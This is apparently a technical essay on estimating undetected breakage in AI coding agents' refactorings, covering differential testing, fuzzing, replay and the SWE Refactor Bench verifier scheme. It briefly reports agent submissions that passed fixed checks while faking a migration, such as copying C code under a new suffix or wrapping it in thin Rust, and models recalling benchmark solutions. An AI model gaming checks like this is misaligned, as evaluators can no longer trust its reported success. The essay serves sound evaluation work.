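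The estimate also depends on assuming that each broken refactoring has only one break. If each had two independent breaks, the tests would miss both only 6% of the time, so 30 caught refactorings would imply just two that the tests missed entirely. But about 12 of the 30 would contain a second break that no test had caught, and it could remain after someone fixed the first.

A more serious problem is that agents tend to miss the same sites that the tests miss, rather than breaking sites at random. If the shop's agent broke the same three sites that the tests miss in all 200 refactorings, the tests would catch none of the breaks and the formula would estimate zero hidden breaks, even though every refactoring was broken.

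Calculating d separately for each kind of site helps, as long as the tests catch at least some of the breaks there. For invoice exports, d is zero, so the formula divides by zero and more data from the existing tests can't produce an estimate. The evaluator has to write a test for the export first.

### When the agent can run the same tests

Coding agents normally run the tests and fix what fails, which makes the estimate too low. Among the same 40 broken refactorings, the tests can catch 30 breaks and cannot catch the other 10. If the agent runs the tests before it finishes and repairs 27 of the 30, the tests catch only three at the final check. The formula then gives 3 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 1 hidden break, although there are still 10. If the agent repairs all 30, the estimate is zero.

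The repairs removed only breaks that the tests could detect. The detection rate for the remaining breaks is 3/13, or 23%, even though d for the one-site mutants is still 75%. A better agent makes the estimate worse because it repairs more of the detectable breaks on which the estimate relies.

An evaluator could avoid this by counting the breaks before the agent first runs the tests, but many agents run tests throughout a job, so there may be no suitable point to count them. Using held-back tests is more practical. The evaluator first discards every one-site mutant that the agent's own tests catch, then measures what share of the remaining mutants the held-back tests catch. This share replaces d in the formula, and "caught" becomes the number of refactorings that passed the agent's tests but failed the held-back ones.

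In the shop example, three mutants survive the ordinary tests. A held-back test of the reorder budget would catch one of them, a detection rate of 1/3. If that test failed on four refactorings that had passed everything else, the evaluator would estimate that both sets of tests had missed another 4 × (2/3) / (1/3) = 8 breaks. This assumes that the agent is equally likely to miss the subclass call, the invoice export and the accounting program. With held-back tests for all three, the evaluator could count the breaks at each site without this assumption.

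## How can the old and new programs be compared without written tests?

A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but somebody usually has to work out the right answers. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, calls this the test oracle problem. Refactoring largely avoids it, because the old program still runs and the new one should give the same outputs. Nobody has to know the right figure to detect the shop's wrong reorder budget, because the old version gives 400,000 and the new one gives 4,000 on the same supplier price list.

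A refactoring should preserve the old program's behaviour, including any bugs. A difference between the two programs' results therefore shows that behaviour changed, but not which version is better.

### Faults in tools that developers trusted

A differential test runs the same input on two programs and compares the results. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes giving randomly generated C programs to several compilers and looking for disagreements. Strings of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so the generator had to produce valid programs that resembled real ones. The C standard also leaves the result of some operations open, so two correct compilers can disagree. When compilers disagreed, McKeeman reran the test with extra checks and discarded it if it relied on such an operation.

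Settings count as inputs too. The first test with randomly chosen compiler options exposed a compiler that could not process its own header files.

*Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines* (Daniel, Dig and colleagues, 2007) tested the automatic refactoring commands in two code editors, Eclipse and NetBeans. Developers had long regarded such commands as among the safest ways to change code, and Eclipse 3.2 had over 2,600 unit tests for them. The researchers generated thousands of small Java programs and refactored them in both editors. They then checked whether the results compiled, whether renaming something and then reversing the change restored the original, and whether the two editors produced the same code. In one case, NetBeans was supposed to route every use of a field through new methods but skipped a use in parentheses. The resulting code compiled, so only the comparison with Eclipse's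 output revealed the fault.

The ASTGen Project, named after the team's program generator, eventually listed 47 bug reports, including two duplicates. Most describe compile errors, and only two titles mention a change in behaviour. One likely reason is that the checks compared the text of refactored programs without running them.

SafeRefactor, a tool for Java, compares the two programs by running them. It finds the methods that have the same signature before and after the refactoring, and a random test generator writes tests for them, for two seconds by default. SafeRefactor then runs the tests on both versions and reports any that pass on only one. *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, by Soares, Gheyi and Serey, describes a trial on refactorings of seven real programs with 3,000 to 100,000 lines. The developers had run their own tests and believed that the programs' behaviour had not changed.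 SafeRefactor found two compile errors and an unnoticed change in behaviour in the drawing program JHotDraw.

In *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013) then used SafeRefactor to check 153,444 refactorings of generated programs by Eclipse, NetBeans and a research tool called JRRT. They identified 57 bugs that caused compile errors and 63 that changed behaviour. JRRT's developers rejected four of the reports because the developers counted only calls inside the program, while SafeRefactor allows for outside code calling any public method. The same disagreement could arise over the shop, because its accounting program is outside the repository. A developer who counts only what is inside would say the agent broke two sites instead of three.

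Refactoring tools can also be tested on real programs instead of tiny generated ones. Gligoric, Behrang and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic testing of refactoring engines on real software projects*, found 77 bugs this way in Eclipse's refactoring commands for Java and 43 in those for C. Mongiovi, Gheyi and colleagues (2014), in *Making refactoring safer through impact analysis*, added change impact analysis to SafeRefactor to help choose what to test, and found behaviour changes that had previously gone undetected.

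Python tools have similar faults. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026) found 13 bugs in a tool called Rope by having a language model read the lines changed in 217 refactorings, without running the code. Developers accepted 12 of the reports. In one case, Rope removed a method that converted strings into Word objects as it added them to a list. Python then silently used the standard list method, and the list filled up with plain strings. Reading only the changed lines takes few resources, but Oliveira and colleagues warn that it can miss effects on callers elsewhere. A model that reviews an agent's edit this way also sees only part of the code.

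### Running a comparison step by step

For a refactoring, a comparison can go as follows:

1. Choose the outputs that have to stay the same.
2. Generate valid inputs.
3. Run both versions on each input from the same starting state.
4. Compare return values, errors and printed output, along with side effects such as changed files and database records.
5. Run the old version again and set aside any output that differs from its own first run.
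6. Shrink each remaining case to a short counterexample, a runnable test that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored one.

In the shop, step 1 selects the totals, the invoices and the nightly JSON file, but not the return value of parse_price, which is supposed to change.

Fuzzing can automate step 2. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, and a coverage-guided fuzzer tracks which code earlier inputs ran and steers later ones towards new paths. Raw fuzzer output is mostly invalid for a program that expects, say, a sorted list. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model writes a short generator that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into valid inputs. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences and sends any failures back to the model for repair. It then runs both programs on up to 1,000 different inputs, with a default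 limit of 60 seconds.

Dristi and Dwyer tested DIFUZZI on pairs of short programs. In some pairs, the second program was a separately written solution that behaved differently from the first. DIFUZZI detected the difference in 92% of these pairs, while the best of three language models detected it in 82% by reading the code. Every counterexample from DIFUZZI was real, because the tool had already run it.

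DIFUZZI treats an input as valid only if the original program finishes normally on it, which would cause problems when checking refactored code. If the old parse_price raised an error for an empty price and the refactored version returned zero, the generator would probably never supply the empty price that reveals the difference. An evaluator should also include inputs that make the old program fail.

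The old and new programs can match on thousands of inputs and still differ on a rare one. If a share q of the generated inputs would expose the break, the chance of finding it with n independent inputs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1,000 inputs, that chance is almost 100% for a q of 1%, 63% for 0.1% and 10% for 0.01%. Because q depends on the generator, a break that affects every invoice still has a q of zero if no generated input leads to an invoice. A person, or an agent that writes comparison tests, can choose inputs meant to reach the code that the generator misses.

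Step 5 can also hide a break. An invoice that prints the current time differs on every run. An evaluator who excludes the whole invoice from the comparison will also miss any change in the price, so it is safer to mask only the time.

### Why a proof is rarely available

Equivalence checking means trying to prove that two programs behave the same on every possible input. No algorithm can do this for all programs. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that any analysis of how two programs differ must therefore be unsound or incomplete, so it will sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

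Symbolic execution can compare the two programs by running each with unknowns in place of actual values. It collects the conditions that the unknowns must meet for each path through the code, and a solver then looks for values that give different results in the two versions. Suppose the old checkout waives the delivery charge when the total is above 5000 cents, and the new one waives it when the total is at least 50.00. A solver can find that the versions differ only at 50.00. A test of 2,000 totals, picked uniformly at random from 0.01 to 1,000.00, has only about a 2% chance of including that amount.

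Symbolic execution becomes harder as the number of possible paths through a program grows. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions already allow about a million paths, and loops add more. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, consider the method intractable for very large programs for this reason. It is more practical for a single function with simple inputs, such as the rule for the delivery charge. Even then, a proof covers only the code and outputs included in it, so a proof about the checkout would not cover the accounting program.

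### Models break code they can see in full

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, February 2026) used fuzzing to measure how often language models change a program's behaviour when they refactor it. Six models each rewrote 364 short Python programs twice, once to make them faster and once to make them simpler. The prompts told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. The researchers removed results that did not compile or ran out of time, which left 3,538 of the 4,368.

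They ran each usable refactoring and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. A single mismatch was enough to count the pair as not equivalent:

| Benchmark | Existing tests per program | Usable refactorings | Not equivalent | Of these, passed all existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 (22.4%) |
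| Total | | 3,538 | 933 (26%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The share of new programs that were not equivalent to the old ones ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying code was about as risky as speeding it up.

The existing tests missed about a fifth of the changes in behaviour. APPS has seven times as many tests per program as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests run the same code paths. If every refactoring that preserved behaviour passed its tests, about 7% of the refactorings that passed (202 of 2,807) had still changed behaviour.

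These rates are weak evidence about current agents. Most of the models were already old when the study came out, and all six rewrote each program in one attempt without running any tests. The programs were small exercises, far simpler than a repository. A single mismatch was enough to fail a refactoring, so some failures may come from differences that no user would care about. But the fuzzer may also have missed rare differences.

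The models saw every line of the program they were changing, so no unread caller or configuration file can explain the 933 failures. In the earlier formula for the expected number of broken sites, p(read) was well above zero for these models.

A raw breakage rate for agents in a large repository therefore cannot be attributed to partial context alone. Suppose an agent breaks 12 of 100 refactorings when it searches for the code itself, and 8 of the same 100 when someone shows it every dependent site. Partial context would explain a net increase of about four breaks, and the other eight would need a different explanation.

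### Databases, clocks, networks and files

DIFUZZI needs programs that run on their own, and it compares only return values and printed output. Most large repositories contain code that also depends on a database, the time of day and other services. These are inputs as well, and an evaluator has to hold them steady for both versions:

| Input | What can go wrong | How to control it | What to compare |
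|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The first run changes records that the second run reads | Restore the same copy before every run | The records after the run |
| Clock and random numbers | Dates and order numbers differ between runs | Fix the time and the random seed | Any output that uses them |
| Network | Another service gives a different answer the second time | Replay recorded answers | The requests that the program sends |
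| Files | One run leaves a file that the next run reads | Start every run in a fresh folder | The contents of every file written |
| Configuration | Both versions skip code that a setting turns off | Repeat the comparison with each set of settings in real use | The results under each set |

With these controls, a comparison could expose all three of the shop's broken sites, because the reorder budget, the invoice and the JSON file would differ between the versions. The difference in the invoice would appear only if the test configuration included the setting that names parse_price.

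Ferenczi and colleagues at American Express tried this on a COBOL program of 33,429 lines that coding agents were helping to translate into Java. Translation is a bigger change than refactoring, but it also has to preserve behaviour. Each test case combined starting values with a "tape", which recorded in time order the answers that databases and other outside systems would give. The researchers restored the same starting data before each run. They ran every case twice on the COBOL version and kept it only if both runs matched. Then they ran the Java version and compared its printed output, calls to outside systems, final variables and some of its output files with those of the COBOL version.

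The comparison exposed 61 defects in the Java code. After repairs, the two versions agreed on all 849 cases, which together ran 78% of the program's branches. The researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java version to test how well the comparison detects them, and it caught 214 (47.6%). Among faults in code that the cases ran, it caught all 43 deleted file writes but none of the 35 errors in rounding or precision. The researchers examined 32 of the undetected faults. Six had no effect on behaviour, and the other 26 would have shown only with input values that none of the relevant cases contained.

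So all 849 results can match even when the test detects fewer than half of the faults. Planting faults is a good way to check a differential test, as it is for a written test suite.

For some files, the comparison checked only that the program had written to them, not what it wrote. In the shop, this check would confirm that the nightly JSON file was written but miss the wrong price inside it.

A tape can also raise false alarms. If a correct refactoring replaces two database lookups with one, or swaps their order, the tape may have no matching answer, which makes the run fail. A working copy of the database avoids this problem but takes more setup.

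### Replaying recorded traffic

Generated inputs may not resemble what users do, so many companies record real requests and run them through both versions. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) points out that someone still has to pick the relevant requests out of the noise before a recording can serve as a regression test. The old program at least supplies the expected results.

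Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google for *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019). Hundreds of teams at Google used differential tests, often with data sampled from production. Engineers valued the tests for showing effects on parts of a system that they had not edited and did not know well, which is where an agent with partial context is likely to do damage. But 66 of the 117 complained that the tests took too long, and about 50 complained that the results were unreliable. When one team compared a program with itself, the results indicated a significant regression. An evaluator should run this check first to find out what rate of false alarms to expect.

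Privacy rules can limit when a comparison takes place. Google did not allow engineers to run production data through uncommitted code changes, so a break that only production data would expose could pass every check made before the change was accepted.

Replay is also hard to isolate from the live system. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta replays recorded requests on the old and new versions of its recommendation services. Simulated versions of the surrounding services may leave out behaviour that matters. Full copies need current data, because out-of-date data can change a request's result for reasons unrelated to the edit. If the test version calls live services, it can damage them. In one case, an experimental change sent badly formed data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines could not serve requests until someone restarted them.

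Meta uses separate copies of services where it can. Where it can't, it monitors the shared services, stops experiments that seem to cause trouble, and limits how many machines an experiment can reach. Over 90 days, the separate copies had more than 200,000 abnormal shutdowns without directly affecting the machines that serve users. The shop would need similar protection, or a replay could send wrong prices to the real accounting program.

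A recording contains only what happened while it was being made. If the shop exports invoices at the end of the month, replaying a recording from the middle of the month will never run the export, however many requests the recording holds. An evaluator can check which dependent sites in the impact set the replay missed, and write inputs for them.

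## Can other agents find the differences that fixed tests miss?

A coding agent can read the old and new versions of a program and choose inputs on which they seem likely to behave differently. If it writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one, anyone can run the test and confirm the difference without trusting the agent's opinion.

SWE Refactor Bench, published in August 2026, uses agents this way on a large scale. Its tasks are migrations to a new language, framework, platform or build system. As in a refactoring, the project's behaviour has to stay the same.

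### Three stages of checking

Each of the 20 tasks starts from a release of a real open-source project. In one, the agent rewrites cmark, a C library for processing Markdown text, in Rust. In another, it moves the database engine SQLite, with 358,006 lines of code, to WebAssembly, a portable format for running programs. The smallest project, a file-upload server, has 803 lines. The agent has 6 to 30 hours, depending on the task, and no internet access. Its written instructions list the requirements but don't describe the tests.

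The benchmark's developers ran eight models at various effort settings, which gave 26 combinations. Each combination attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs. They checked each submission in up to three stages:

1. In the migration audit, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the submitted code and checks it against five to ten criteria, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It judges each criterion three times and the majority decides. The submission has to meet them all.
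2. The submission then has to match results recorded from the original program. There are 130,118 of these fixed checks, ranging from 113 for a route planner to 21,769 for a small web application. The agent's environment does not contain them.
3. Six coding agents, called verifiers, each get an hour and the source code of both versions. A verifier breaks the submission if it produces a runnable counterexample.

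The developers accept a submission only if none of the six verifiers breaks it. The published scores fit this formula, where s is the number of verifiers that find no counterexample:

- score = 0 if the submission fails the audit or any fixed check
- score = 40 + 10 × s otherwise

For example, the submissions that reached the verifiers withstood 3.94 of them on average, and their average score was 79.43.

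A submission that all six verifiers break still gets 40 points, so the number of accepted submissions is easier to interpret than the average score. Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting had the highest average, 47.0. Its five accepted migrations earned 500 of its 940 points, and six broken ones earned the other 440.

### Why an untouched repository passes every test

In the earlier notation, a behavioural test checks whether o(P) = o(P′), where P is the old program and P′ the new one. If the agent returns the old program unchanged, P′ is P and the equality holds for every observation o, so adding more tests can't reveal that nothing was changed. The developers use this fact to check their own setup by scoring each original program against itself and rejecting the task unless the program passes every test.

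In 30 of the 520 runs, the submission passed every fixed check but failed the audit. A submission can do this crudely, for example by copying the C code into a file with a new suffix or by using a thin layer of Rust that passes every call to the old C code.

Other cases are more debatable. On the cmark task, Claude Opus 5 at high effort wrote Rust code that passed all 4,184 fixed checks and met seven of the eight audit criteria. It failed the other one because it reproduced the C program's data layout and manual memory management almost piece by piece. People usually move from C to Rust for memory safety, which this version did not provide. I think the rejection is fair, but someone who only wanted to get rid of the C compiler might have accepted it. All five cmark submissions that passed every fixed check failed this same criterion.

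The audit therefore needs some judgement. To check the model's verdicts, two software engineering researchers judged 156 runs from six tasks by the same criteria, without seeing those verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140 runs (89.7%). The model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements, rejecting about one in six of the migrations that the researchers considered genuine. This made little difference to the final results, because 12 of those 14 submissions also failed a fixed check. The researchers split the six tasks between them, three each, so we don't know how often two people would agree.

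### From 520 runs to 28 accepted migrations

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed check | 150 |
| Failed the audit but passed every fixed check | 30 |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one fixed check | 252 |
| Passed both, but a verifier found a counterexample | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |
| Total | 520 |

In all, 340 runs passed the audit, 88 of those also passed every fixed check, and 28 of the 88 also passed the verifiers. An evaluator using only the fixed checks would have counted 118 successes, more than four times the 28 that passed all three.

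Many of the failed submissions came close to passing. Among the 340 migrated submissions, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks. Across all 520 runs, 18 submissions missed exactly one check. Different models sometimes missed the same check. In a web application that agents moved from the Vue framework to React, four models changed the address where the home page ends up, which breaks existing bookmarks and shared links. In PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, five models lost the package description, so the project's public download page would have been blank. Agents evidently make some of the same mistakes, which is a problem for any estimate that treats their mistakes as independent.

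The 88 submissions that passed both the audit and the fixed checks are the most relevant to hidden breakage, because any faults in them had gone undetected. Verifiers broke 60 of them (68%), taking a median of 17 minutes to find a counterexample. Verifiers that found nothing stopped after a median of 33 minutes, out of the hour they were allowed.

The 68% depends heavily on the choice of tasks, though. Four tasks supplied 61 of the 88 submissions:

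| Task | Reached the verifiers | Broken | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCryptodome, to a new build system | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| QuickJS, to three processor architectures | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Gson, to a new build system | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Upload server, to a different request router | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| The other 16 tasks | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 88 | 60 | 28 |

The share that verifiers broke ranges from 31% for the upload server to 100% for Gson, a Java JSON library. With so much variation, another set of 20 tasks could easily give a very different overall rate.

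In the three build-system tasks, agents could mostly leave the product's own code alone, and their submissions passed the fixed checks more often than in any other category. Verifiers still broke 28 of the 34 submissions that reached them. Someone reviewing a refactor only for edits to the program's functions would miss changes in how the project is built and packaged.

### An extra space and a leftover file

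One counterexample comes from ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. The task was to replace its web framework, Gin, with another called chi. ChartMuseum accepts uploads at one address either as a web form, which can contain several parts, or as a raw file. It chooses between two upload handlers by reading the Content-Type header, a line in the request that describes the format. The break happens like this:

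1. A client sends a form with the header `multipart/form-data ; boundary=abc`, which has a space before the semicolon.
2. The original program cuts the header at the first space or semicolon. This leaves `multipart/form-data`, and the request goes to the form handler.
3. The migrated program cuts only at the semicolon. The space stays on the end, the text no longer matches, and the request goes to the other handler.

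The benchmark's developers describe the original rule as a detail of Gin that they did not know about when they wrote the fixed checks. But the HTTP standard's grammar for this header, which van Kesteren (2014) quotes in *RFC Errata*, allows optional whitespace before the semicolon. A later draft that Reschke (2021) quotes in a mailing-list message allows it too. A client could therefore follow the standard and still have its upload go to the wrong handler.

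The SQLite counterexample is less serious. In one of its modes, SQLite first writes changes to a log file (ending in -wal) and keeps an index to that log in a second file (ending in -shm). The verifier's test copies the logged changes into the main database, then switches back to an older mode that needs neither file. The original SQLite deletes both files, but the WebAssembly version leaves the index behind. The test shows no damage to the stored data. A script that expects no leftover files could fail, but most users would probably never notice.

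Only one SQLite submission reached the verifiers. Its score of 60 implies that four of the six broke it.

### The choice of verifier changes the result

The two verifiers running Claude Opus 5 broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions. The other four, running different models, broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. One Opus verifier was told what kind of difference to look for, while the other could look anywhere, and they ran at different effort settings. Their results were still close, so the model seems to matter much more than the instructions.

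Without the two Opus verifiers, the developers would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. "Accepted" therefore means only that a submission survived an hour of checking by each agent in this group. A group with stronger models would probably accept fewer, so scores from different dates are comparable only if the same verifiers check all the submissions.

The weaker verifiers still contributed. Eleven submissions were broken by only one of the six verifiers, and in four of those cases it was a weaker one. Removing one verifier at random would have let almost two more broken submissions through on average (11/6). A seventh verifier would therefore probably break one or two of the 28 accepted submissions, and a much stronger one might break more.

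Claude Opus 5 also wrote some of the submissions it checked, so it may have favoured its own. The Opus verifiers broke 40.8% of the submissions Opus had written and 65.0% of the others. The other verifiers showed a similar gap, 17.1% against 29.1%, so the likelier explanation is that Opus's submissions contained fewer faults.

Verifiers can also be too harsh. A test could check which version it is running on and fail on the new one without showing any difference in behaviour. The developers reject such tests and give the verifiers a list of what they may and may not examine. For cmark, the list forbids complaints about the internal layout of data and about behaviour that the original also gets wrong.

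*VerifierBench* (2026) includes a case in which an agent-written check was too strict. For one Django task, two agents each wrote a program to judge solutions, and both programs rejected all ten wrong solutions. One program accepted all four correct solutions, but the other rejected them because they edited a file it did not allow them to change. An evaluator who tried the two programs only on wrong solutions would have rated them equally good.

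Requiring verifiers to run the test on both programs prevents that mistake, because a test of behaviour does not depend on which file changed. But a verifier can still test behaviour that should not count. Before using verifiers to evaluate refactorings, an evaluator should try them on some correct ones, such as a version with only private variables renamed, and have people inspect every counterexample the verifiers produce.

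### Does anyone need the old behaviour?

A counterexample proves that two programs behave differently. Hidden breakage also requires that somebody depends on the old behaviour, and an agent that keeps searching may find differences that affect nobody. For example, the original go-yaml, a Go library for reading YAML configuration files, accepts a comma in place of the decimal point in a time such as 21:59:43,10, but only because it uses Go's standard time parser. A version rewritten in Zig treats the same value as ordinary text.

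Hyrum's law gives a reason to count even this. Under the law, once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. Hyrum Wright, after whom the law is named, says in SE Radio's *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024) that the observation came from many years of maintenance across Google's code. On this view, all 60 broken submissions could cause trouble for someone.

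Others define a break by what a project's maintainers have promised. Google's *OSS Library Breaking Change Policy* covers changes to "supported functionality" that force customers to do work when they upgrade, and it advises library owners to document which uses they support. Feathers, in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, warns that users can otherwise force a project to keep compatibility its maintainers do not want. Maintainers can hardly improve anything if they must permanently preserve every accidental behavior.

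I don't think these positions conflict as much as they seem to. Hyrum's law predicts that some user will notice a change, while a documented contract determines whether the maintainers owe that user a fix. The law applies only when there are enough users. The maintainers of a popular library can't find out who relies on how it handles commas, but the shop in the earlier example can list every program that reads its nightly file.

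Some differences are so unlikely to cause harm that developers can ignore them. In Microsoft's *Every public change is a breaking change*, Eric Lippert describes an odd feature of C# that means almost any change to a type's public interface could, in theory, stop someone else's code from compiling. The code that would break is so contrived that his team decided to disregard this kind of break when assessing changes.

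The purpose of the edit matters too. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes tests which pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change. They asked engineers about 41 such failures, to find out whether the new behaviour was intended. The engineers confirmed eight as real problems, four of which would have led to serious failures. The code changes were of all kinds, and many were meant to alter behaviour. When the stated purpose is refactoring, the system's rules treat any specific change in behaviour as suspicious. But they also treat a test that requires a particular order of key-value pairs as a likely false alarm, so some observable behaviour doesn't count even in refactoring.

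*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that runs generated tests on the old and new versions of a Python project and uses a language model to check whether each difference fits the developers' description of the change. It found 30 code changes with unintended effects, of which 19 introduced a bug and 11 accidentally fixed one. One of the 19 bugs came from a change to how a function in the scientific library SciPy handles arrays, which moved its result for the same numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285.

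Testora's classifier had a precision of 58% and a recall of 60%, so it raised many false alarms and missed many real problems. Newer models may well do better. Deciding what the developer intended is easier for a refactoring, because the code's external behavior should not change. Finding out who would be affected is harder, and a description of the edit seldom includes that information.

### How to grade a counterexample

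SWE Refactor Bench treats all valid counterexamples alike, since one is enough to reject a submission. That is a sensible rule for a strict test of equivalence. To estimate hidden breakage, I would grade each counterexample by the evidence that someone relies on the old behaviour:

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A known user, dependent site or recorded request relies on it | The shop's accounting program expects prices in cents |
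| Promised | Documentation or a public standard covers it | ChartMuseum mishandles a header that HTTP allows |
| Plausible | Ordinary use could reach it, but no promise or known user exists | SQLite leaves behind a file it used to delete |
| Contrived | Only an unrealistic use would reveal it | A program relies on the exact wording of an internal debug message |

The evaluator could count the first two grades as breakage, report plausible cases separately and leave out contrived ones. The "promised" grade goes slightly beyond the definition, since it does not require a known user. I would include it because a user who follows the documentation has no reason to expect trouble. The comma in go-yaml would start as plausible and move to confirmed if someone found a real configuration file that contains one.

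How much damage a break does is a separate question. If one upload in 10,000 has the extra space, a million uploads produce about 100 failures, and the people affected may see an error and try again. In the shop, every supplier import gives a wrong reorder budget without any error. Frequency alone isn't a good measure of damage, because one silently corrupted medical record can matter more than a thousand failed uploads. An evaluator should therefore record how often ordinary use triggers the break, how much harm it does each time, and whether anyone would notice.

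At least two people should grade each case without knowing which agent wrote the code, and they should settle the rules before they see any results. Otherwise they would be tempted to dismiss an awkward counterexample as contrived.

Some of the 60 broken submissions in SWE Refactor Bench would probably no longer count as broken under this scheme. If only a quarter of them contained a confirmed or promised break, 15 of the 88 submissions, or 17%, would still count as broken. The quarter is an illustration, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

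### Whole repositories and newer models

The agents in SWE Refactor Bench could read the whole repository, and the study did not vary how much they saw, so we can't attribute the 60 broken submissions to partial context. An agent could easily read all 803 lines of the upload server, yet verifiers broke 4 of the 13 submissions that reached them. An agent is much less likely to have read all of SQLite, but comparing the two tasks would not isolate the effect of reading, because they also differ in the kind of migration and in how thoroughly the fixed checks cover the program.

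The strongest models in the study, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have newer successors, but as of early December 2026 there appear to be no published SWE Refactor Bench scores for those successors. Results from other benchmarks can't substitute for them. On SWE Atlas - Refactoring, from Scale Labs, the best score at launch was 48.57, by the older Claude Opus 4.7, but that score also covers code and documentation quality. The 5.4% acceptance rate on SWE Refactor Bench is therefore best read as a result for mid-2026 models on very large changes.

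Better workflows may help as much as better models. *CodeMeepo* (2026) presents a migration system with eight specialised agent roles that reopens its work plan when it finds differences between the old and new programs. On a background service in real use, these comparisons added four stages to the plan. The finished version passed all 105 tests, while an earlier system, ReCodeAgent, passed 53.

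If agents use such comparisons to repair their own work, evaluators need separate verifiers for the final score, for the same reason they hold back some tests.

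## Do current coding benchmarks miss hidden breakage?

A benchmark can count a refactoring as successful even though it broke something. The chance of this depends on where the break is:

- A wrong edit is a mistake in code that the agent changed, such as a checkout that now divides a price by 100 twice.
- A missed site is code that needed an edit and did not get one, such as the shop's invoice export.
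- An unread dependent is code that needed no edit and that the agent never opened, but that relies on behaviour the agent changed. One example is a caller that breaks because a tidied-up parse_price no longer raises an error for an empty price.

A missed site, like an unread dependent, may be in code the agent never opened. But a complete patch has to change the missed site, so it can be found from the developers' own patch. An unread dependent appears in nobody's patch, so it is much harder for a benchmark to check.

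### What each benchmark checks

Several benchmarks bear on the question besides SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Refactor and SWE-Bench ProMax, which were mentioned earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 harder SWE-bench-style tasks from 41 repositories. RefactorBench consists of 100 handmade refactoring tasks in nine Python projects. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 very large refactorings from the history of real projects. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks written by professional engineers. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) consists of 21 small C++ projects, each designed to tempt an agent into one particular poor design.

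| Benchmark | Files changed per task | Can its tests reach unedited dependents? | Are its tests held back? | How does it check that the job is finished? | Does it record what the agent read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One, in 86% of tasks | Only through test files that the developers edited | Yes | Tests | No |
| SWE-bench Pro | 4.1 | Through the regression tests that reviewers kept | Yes | Tests | No |
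| RefactorBench | 4.3 | Probably not | Unclear | Checks on the source code | Unclear |
| SWE-Refactor | 1.1 | Yes, through the full suite | It uses the project's own tests | RefactoringMiner | No |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | 11.5 | Through the tests that reviewers kept | New and updated tests only | Tests | No, but it counts edited files |
| CodeTaste | 91.5 | Yes, through the full suite | No | About 81 code patterns per task | No |
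| SWE Atlas Refactoring | About 7 | Yes, through relevant existing tests | New and updated tests only | A list of criteria | It counts search and read commands |
| Needle in the Repo | Not reported | Only where the required behaviour involves them | Yes | Checks on the code's structure | No |

The figure for SWE Atlas comes from Scale Labs' statement that SWE Atlas tasks need edits to 1.7 times as many files as SWE-bench Pro tasks. A "yes" in the third column means only that a suitable test would count if the project had one.

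Researchers disagree about how RefactorBench checks refactored code. Xu and colleagues say it has tests, and Shi and colleagues list it as a benchmark that runs code. Thillen and colleagues describe its tests as hand-written checks of the source code and say that none run the program to see whether its behaviour stayed the same. If Thillen and colleagues are right, an agent could break every caller in a way that only shows at run time and still get full marks.

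### Why OpenAI gave up on two benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting the benchmark's scores, which most developers of leading models had treated as standard.

One problem was unfair tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% (about 82). In about 49 tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned. In about 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

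The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some gold patches or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter recalled from Django's release notes.

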